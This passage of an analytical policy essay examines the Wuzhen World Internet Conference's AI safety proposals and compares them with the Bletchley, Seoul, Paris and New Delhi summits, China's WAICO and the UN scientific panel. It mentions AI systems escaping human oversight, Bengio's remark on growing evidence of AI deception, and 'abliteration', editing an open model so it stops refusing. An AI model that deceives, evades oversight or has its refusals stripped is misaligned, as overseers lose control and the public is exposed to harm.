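- **Getting governments, companies, researchers and the public to act together.** The four mechanisms are compliance reviews, compulsory risk assessments with sharing of the results, dispute settlement, and mutual recognition of standards.
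- **Divisions caused by geopolitics and ideology.** The two mechanisms are a worldwide programme of public education about AI, led by the UN's new scientific panel, and a tiered dialogue in which experts discuss routine risks and national leaders the gravest ones.

The last problem is arguably the hardest, since the other 23 mechanisms depend on rival governments agreeing to them, yet the plan's answer to it is the least substantial. Public education will not settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing. The tiered dialogue is more useful because it would give leaders a reason to discuss a serious AI risk before it becomes a crisis, but it would work only if they were willing to talk.

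For each mechanism, the appendix gives the problem, the expected result and an existing precedent. It gives no costs or dates, and seldom specifies who would do the work. The main text has more on institutions. Zeng and colleagues would first improve coordination among the UN bodies that already deal with AI, such as UNESCO on ethics and the International Telecommunication Union on technical standards. They would later set up a new UN platform, with a mandate from the General Assembly, built around the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Governments would gradually take on obligations to it through treaties.

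### The chapter on major risks

Zeng and colleagues devote a section to catastrophic risks, which the 2023 working group left out and the fifteen institutes of 2024 mentioned only twice, briefly. The section covers threats to "strategic security, international peace, and even human survival". They expect the danger to grow as developers approach artificial general intelligence and possibly superintelligence, because a system that can gather resources and carry out complex tasks in many fields could turn a local failure into a global one. Their civilian examples are the collapse of energy supplies, transport or the financial system. They also discuss military AI, which the 2024 report excluded. They warn that people could lose control of autonomous weapons, and that a local conflict could escalate as far as nuclear weapons.

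The paper credits some existing work, including joint testing by government AI safety institutes and an agreement between the Chinese and American leaders to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. It identifies three gaps: few countries take part in joint testing, controls on the sources of danger are weak, and nobody has a quick way to halt dangerous research internationally. It proposes four remedies.

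The first is a consensus on preventing AI from "running out of human control". It would include principles for trustworthy AI, requirements for AI used in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work, and better tracing of how AI is ultimately used. These measures mainly address misuse by people, which is a different problem from loss of control in the stricter sense, where a system pursues aims its operators cannot correct. The plan commits governments to keeping AI "consistently under human oversight" but doesn't explain how a tester would recognise beforehand that a model might escape that oversight.

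The second remedy, and the most practical, is joint monitoring of frontier models. Countries would test models together, agree on indicators of risk, watch for misuse and assess capabilities regularly. The main obstacle is that a serious test of an unreleased model needs the developer's cooperation, and American and Chinese companies have commercial and national security reasons to refuse access to the other country's government. The plan has no rule on who could demand access.

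The plan's next item is international rules for critical resources, meaning computing power, data and open-source algorithms; the appendix adds chips. Computing power is a sensible place to start because training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find than software. But the plan doesn't propose a threshold above which a developer would have to report a training run, or a body to keep the register. Open-source algorithms are more awkward because Wu Dong promised to support open-source ecosystems on the same day that Zeng's group listed open-source algorithms among the "highly sensitive areas" needing international rules. The two positions are compatible if the rules apply only to the most dangerous models, but the plan doesn't limit them in that way.

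### Working through an emergency

Under the fourth and most drastic remedy, countries would quickly act together when a catastrophic or strategic risk is identified, to suspend hazardous research, halt deployments, or restrict the flow of money and technology. The appendix gives the WHO's Emergency Committee as the precedent.

A company that tests an unreleased model would probably be the first to know if the model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. In their second chapter, Zeng and colleagues want to encourage "proactive disclosure" of such findings, but in the fourth they want to require companies to share them. The difference matters because under a voluntary system the company could keep quiet, and the emergency mechanism would never start.

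If the company did report it, somebody would have to decide whether the evidence was strong enough, and the plan sets no threshold. Experts could reasonably disagree over whether the beginner would have managed with a search engine, or would still fail in the laboratory. Health officials can confirm an outbreak more easily because hospitals and laboratories in several countries can check it independently, whereas outsiders can't examine a model on a company's own servers.

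Then somebody would have to declare the emergency. At the WHO, the director-general makes that decision on the advice of a committee of outside experts, under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such cases. AI has no equivalent official. The plan contains three possible substitutes, and the authors don't choose between them. The UN's scientific panel could help classify the risk, but it is an advisory body. The high-level dialogue would bring in governments with authority, but they might spend weeks arguing, especially if one of them is home to the company. The third option, the new UN platform, doesn't exist yet.

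Even a quick declaration would not stop the company. After declaring a health emergency, the WHO's director-general issues recommendations, but governments are free to ignore them, as many did in early 2020 when they restricted travel against the WHO's advice. The WHO cannot give orders to a private firm. Suspending an experiment or freezing a company's money requires an order with legal force, so the WHO is a precedent only for declaring an emergency.

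In practice only the government with jurisdiction over the company could make it stop, using its own laws. If that government refused, a mandate from the General Assembly would not help, because the Assembly cannot order a state to act in such a matter. The Security Council can, but the United States and China each have a veto. A new treaty could create the missing power, and the paper suggests treaties, but it also notes that international rules take years to negotiate while AI changes monthly or even weekly.

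The mechanism could still help somewhat without any power to compel. Governments could agree in advance whom to call, what evidence to send, and what each would do at home after a warning. That would help in the example above, where the model is still on the company's servers. It would help much less once a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are public, because no government can recall thousands of copies.

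### Inequality and money

Zeng and colleagues argue that a global system needs wider participation to be fair and effective. They cite the 2024 report of a UN advisory body on which Zeng sat, which found that 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives and only seven countries took part in all of them. Most of the absent countries are in the Global South. Zeng and colleagues also cite an index of 40 countries, only six of which had signed all five main international declarations on AI safety.

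Some governments may have been absent because they had other priorities, not because they were excluded. But the paper makes a good case that a lack of money and equipment is part of the reason. It reports that countries of the Global North have 75% of the world's most powerful supercomputers, while Africa has less than 1%. Relative to income per person, the chips used for AI often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich ones.

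The chapter misquotes Stanford's AI Index on private investment in AI in 2024, giving about $10.91 billion for the United States and $930 million for China. The figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) are ten times as large, at $109 billion and $9.3 billion. The most likely cause is a translation error, since Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million. The ratio of nearly twelve to one is correct, so the error doesn't affect the argument about concentration, but it would lead a reader to badly underestimate how much money a development fund would need to make a difference. American private investment rose to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

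The financing proposals are more specific than anything in WIC's earlier AI reports. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the World Bank and regional development banks set up special AI funds and issue bonds for AI development. Public and private investors would pool money to build computing centres in developing countries. Countries that met agreed targets for building up their technology would get debt relief.

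Debt relief of this kind would free money for a government to spend and give it a reason to carry out its plans. It would also reward the countries best able to meet a target, which are unlikely to be the ones furthest behind. The proposal doesn't specify who would set the targets, which lenders would give up their repayments, or how large any of the funds would be. Duties would vary with a country's means, so a poor country would not have to pay for the same safety apparatus as the United States or China. The leading developers would be responsible for assessing the risks of their own frontier models.

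### Export controls and the plan's reception

The authors blame part of the inequality on restrictions on advanced chips. They accuse "some countries" of using export controls and "technological blockades" to gain a strategic advantage, and of making rules in "small cliques". They don't name the United States in these passages, but one of the two sources they cite is a Brookings article arguing that an American export rule would damage American leadership in AI.

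They maintain that the controls have failed to stop AI from spreading, but also that limits on the chip trade are a root cause of the gap between countries. These claims fit together poorly. Both could be true if the controls raise costs without preventing progress, but the authors don't make that argument. They also don't discuss the main reason Washington gives for the controls, which is to keep advanced chips from China's military. In proposing international rules on computing power, they accept that some control over chips may be necessary, but they object to one country or a small group deciding alone.

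Independent assessments of the plan are hard to find. According to WIC's account of the launch, experts were unanimous in their praise. China Daily (2025) reported that the more than 30 participants in a seminar reviewing the draft on 12 September, some of them members of the programme, liked the overview but asked for "more targeted and operational" recommendations and a better balance between foresight and feasibility. The emergency mechanism suggests that the final version only partly met that request.

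The programme plans to publish a report on frontier AI safety every year, starting with the one that experts discussed in March 2026. The World Internet Conference scheduled that report's release for that November's summit. Science and Technology Daily's summary of the summit's results does not mention the report, but it covers only a few of the documents released there.

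## How Wuzhen compares with other international meetings on AI safety

Four other international efforts deal with many of the same issues as Wuzhen. Governments take turns hosting the AI summit series, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. China also holds a yearly World AI Conference in Shanghai, where it founded an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2026. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue. The newest is the Paris Call, a declaration that France arranged in November 2026.

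| Meeting | Who convenes | Who attends | Who signs | What companies promise | What continues between meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | A different host government each time | Leaders, ministers, developers, researchers | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley, over 80 countries at New Delhi | Safety frameworks with risk thresholds (Seoul) | The International AI Safety Report and joint model testing |
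| Shanghai conference | The Chinese government | Leaders, ministers, companies | 29 countries, for WAICO | Nothing under the WAICO agreement, which only governments signed | WAICO, based in Shanghai |
| UN panel and dialogue | The General Assembly | Governments, companies, academics | Nobody | Nothing | Reports by 40 experts |
| Paris Call | France | Leaders and company heads, many by video | Nine countries and nine companies | Shutdown mechanisms, some outside testing | Planned sharing of test results and incident alerts |
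| Wuzhen | WIC, with China's internet regulator and Zhejiang province | Officials, executives and academics | Nobody | Nothing | The AI committee, its reports and the training academy |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government called the first summit because it was worried about the most capable models, and it invited China although some politicians in the governing party objected. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the EU. The signatories recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". WIC's ten points a week later did not cover this subject. On the second day of the British summit, a smaller group of governments, without China, took the more practical step of agreeing with leading Western developers that governments should help test new models before release.

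Companies made their most specific promises at the Seoul summit of May 2024, which South Korea and Britain hosted. Sixteen of them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them. Nobody can penalise a company for breaking these commitments, and several missed the deadline for publishing a framework. Still, outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework and followed it, whereas they cannot check compliance with WIC's ten points.

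In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made safety commitments of their own through a Chinese industry alliance. The Chinese government was more cautious, attending the Seoul summit but not signing the ministers' statement.

The positions were reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI along with about 60 other governments and organisations, while the United States and Britain refused. In *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, Davies attributes the refusals to the weakness of the text, which critics called "devoid of any meaning", rather than to opposition to AI safety. This explanation fits Britain, whose government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity and avoided hard questions of national security. It fits the United States less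 well, because Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and China. The companies made modest new promises to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Across the four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while the promises about dangerous models became weaker. Wuzhen has always been closer to the later summits, with very wide attendance and no commitments.

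### A scientific report and joint tests

The summit series has two products that Wuzhen lacks. One is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Researchers review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what dangers it poses and how well safeguards work. About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate experts who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments accept the same account of the facts even when they disagree about policy. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

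China contributes to this work. Zeng Yi was its nominee on the expert panel for the first edition, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University was a senior adviser, so two of the six chairs of WIC's AI committee worked on it. WIC's own 2025 report differed in that Chinese authors wrote it and it consisted mainly of proposals. The committee's planned yearly report on frontier safety could come closer if its writers assess evidence and include people who disagree with one another.

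The other product is joint testing. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of government AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a joint test, several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare their scores. Where the scores differ, they look for the cause, which may be the language of the questions, the software settings or the grading method. In 2025 Singapore led an exercise in which members tested, in several languages, whether AI agents would leak private data or assist fraud. Joint tests make it more likely that a result from one country will be meaningful in another, but they don't certify a model as safe.

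China is not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Its own counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of research bodies launched around the time of the Paris summit. The American institute evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, but did so alone, using copies it had downloaded. In WIC's 2025 report, Zeng and colleagues proposed joint global monitoring and listed the existing network under the achievements of the United States. An obvious reason the two governments have not gone further is that the most useful tests reveal exactly how a model could help somebody attack a computer network or make a weapon, and rivals are reluctant to show each other such results.

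Countries and companies can cooperate on less sensitive safety work. In April 2025 Singapore's government gathered researchers, staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China. They produced a list of research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who contributed to the list, said the companies could share safety concerns without giving away their "secret sauce".

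### Shanghai and the new treaty organisation

Wuzhen's closest competitor is the Shanghai conference, also in China. At its July 2025 meeting, Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO, and the government issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan covers much the same subjects as WIC: computing infrastructure, open-source cooperation, standards, safety and help for developing countries.

Some participants said frankly that there was little agreement. According to a summary by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), the institute's dean, Xue Lan, presented a study that found the international consensus on AI fragile and enforcement weak. John Higgins, who leads WIC's standards programme, said that the United States was fixated on winning, Europe was holding discussions and China was building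 frameworks, and that nobody was coordinating them.

A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding China's organisation, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, lists the founders besides China as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. With China, these add up to 29, so the United States and the large European economies are not among the founders.

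Xi Jinping opened the conference the next day and described WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said every nation needed a seat at the table. Xinhua's accounts of the agreement mention the aims of beneficial, safe and fair AI, but no inspections, shared tests or duties for developers. WAICO may do little about safety. But its members are governments, unlike WIC's, so China no longer needs Wuzhen to become an intergovernmental body.

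### The UN panel and dialogue

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's method resembles that of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's remit is wider than the report's and includes the economy, human rights, culture and child safety.

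The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It said governments face a dilemma because they need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Bengio said more bluntly that, with growing evidence of deception by AI systems, there was no scientific guarantee that more capable ones would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

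The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Participants called for an inclusive governance system and for a move from abstract ethics to implementation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Song Haitao, a panel member who heads a Shanghai research institute, said that developing countries lacked the means to assess technology, audit its safety and help set standards. He recommended open-source AI, which they could adapt to local needs. Wang and Chen report his remarks in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua article, and write that the second dialogue will be held in New York in May 2027.

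The UN dialogue covers Wuzhen's themes in a forum where every government has a right to speak. It has its own weakness, since it produces no obligations. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, notes that governments and companies do not agree on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them.

A treaty organisation in Shanghai and a scientific panel at the UN leave Wuzhen with a narrower role. It can train officials, work on technical standards, bring Chinese and foreign companies together, and keep the foreign researchers in its safety programme in touch with Chinese developers.

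### Wuzhen in November 2026

The Chinese government nevertheless gave the 2026 summit more political weight than the 2024 one, which a vice-premier attended. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening speech on 3 November to about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions. He said technology should strengthen people's abilities and not make them subordinate to it. He promised technology transfer and digital infrastructure for the Global South, and opposed a "digital iron curtain", according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026).

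Unlike in 2024, a Western government also had a speaker at the opening. Yolanda Díaz, Spain's second deputy prime minister, said the summit "showcases a way of common governance" and that she wanted open-source, inclusive AI, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026).

The summit's title included open source for the first time. Joseph Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said that only open source could make AI widespread. Alibaba publishes the Qwen models, so he had a commercial interest in the claim, but it has some support. Xinhua reported that Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist in Uganda, used Qwen to build a system that gives farmers advice in local languages. He chose Qwen because it was cheaper, easier to adapt and better at Ugandan languages.

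Openness makes safety harder in one respect, since nobody can recall a downloaded model. The summit's 18 proposals on open AI include a group on security and trust. *从两个视角，盘点2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会* (2026), a round-up by Xu Yiping for the Shanghai news site The Paper, reports that they also recommend that governments and companies treat openness as the starting point for governance. Six of the 27 sub-forums were directly about governance. Xu quotes Higgins as saying that safety could not depend on luck or a handful of top scholars. He wanted uniform assessments, test plans that countries can share, and mutually recognised certificates. The institutes' network has begun work on the assessments and test plans without China.

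Ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries held a separate meeting on people-centred AI, which is the best evidence that Wuzhen is becoming more like an intergovernmental meeting. Science and Technology Daily reported that they "exchange[d] views on international cooperation" but mentioned no joint statement. The 18 proposals were addressed to governments, but the published accounts name no government that adopted them. Wuzhen's attendance has therefore become more like that of an intergovernmental meeting, but it has hardly moved towards producing a text agreed by governments, as the 28 countries at Bletchley did.

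### The Paris Call

Four days after the Wuzhen summit closed, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a much smaller meeting at the Élysée Palace. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, and noted that China, the United States, Google and Meta had not signed.

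The developers promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They also promised to disclose known risks and support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories agreed to publish test results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings, and governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The developers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration" in open models, in which somebody edits a downloaded model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

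Much of the Call is loosely worded. A company can decide for itself that outside testing isn't appropriate, and Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak. Even so, outsiders can hold OpenAI or Anthropic to what they promised in the Call, and no developer has made a comparable promise at Wuzhen.

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits earlier efforts, including the Seoul commitments and a UN Security Council meeting, but none of China's initiatives. The two largest AI powers, the United States and China, did not join the agreement, and their presidents' remarks in Shenzhen ten days later suggest that they had different reasons. Donald Trump rejected global regulation because he feared it would slow innovation, while Xi Jinping wanted AI to stay under human control and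 offered cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l'IA* (2026). Xi's position is compatible with most of the Paris text, so China's absence probably has more to do with who wrote the text and who attended than with its content.

### Two readings of Wuzhen

On a favourable reading, Wuzhen includes people whom other meetings leave out. Guests came from 138 countries and regions in 2026, while nine governments signed in Paris. It also gives safety researchers a regular way to meet Chinese developers. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who lead WIC's safety programme, made a case for such contact in a 2020 paper with three colleagues, well before the programme existed. They argued that people often underestimate how much distrust comes from misunderstandings between cultures rather than from fundamental disagreements, and that academics can help to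 clear up these misunderstandings. WIC's 2025 report discussed catastrophic risks that the 2023 working group had left out, which is some evidence that the contact has an effect.

David Bandurski of the China Media Project gave the unfavourable reading in 2022, when he expected WIC's foreign members to be tokens. The regulator's statement that the AI committee would help promote China's perspective supports him, as does much of the publicity. Tao and Yin (2026) wrote in the Global Times report *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* that foreign participants were impressed by China's advances. Li Qiang's phrase "digital iron curtain" is part of the same campaign against American technology controls as the complaints in WIC's reports. Yang's finding that the major Western governments in effect boycott the summit still largely holds, although Díaz's speech is an exception.

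Both readings can be true, because a government can use a conference to promote its policies while researchers there have a useful conversation. It is less clear whether the researchers need Wuzhen for this. Singapore's meeting brought Chinese participants together with staff of the leading American developers, who are missing from WIC's safety programme. At the UN dialogue in Geneva, Xue Lan's institute held a side event with the Simon Institute, a Swiss organisation that works on long-term governance. Wuzhen's advantage over such meetings is that its committee is permanent and close to the Chinese regulator. Its closeness to the regulator could help a good safety proposal reach the people who write China's rules, but it also makes it harder for anyone in the programme to criticise them. A foreign co-author on the next frontier safety report, or a published disagreement between its contributors,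 would be better evidence for the favourable reading than another long list of names.
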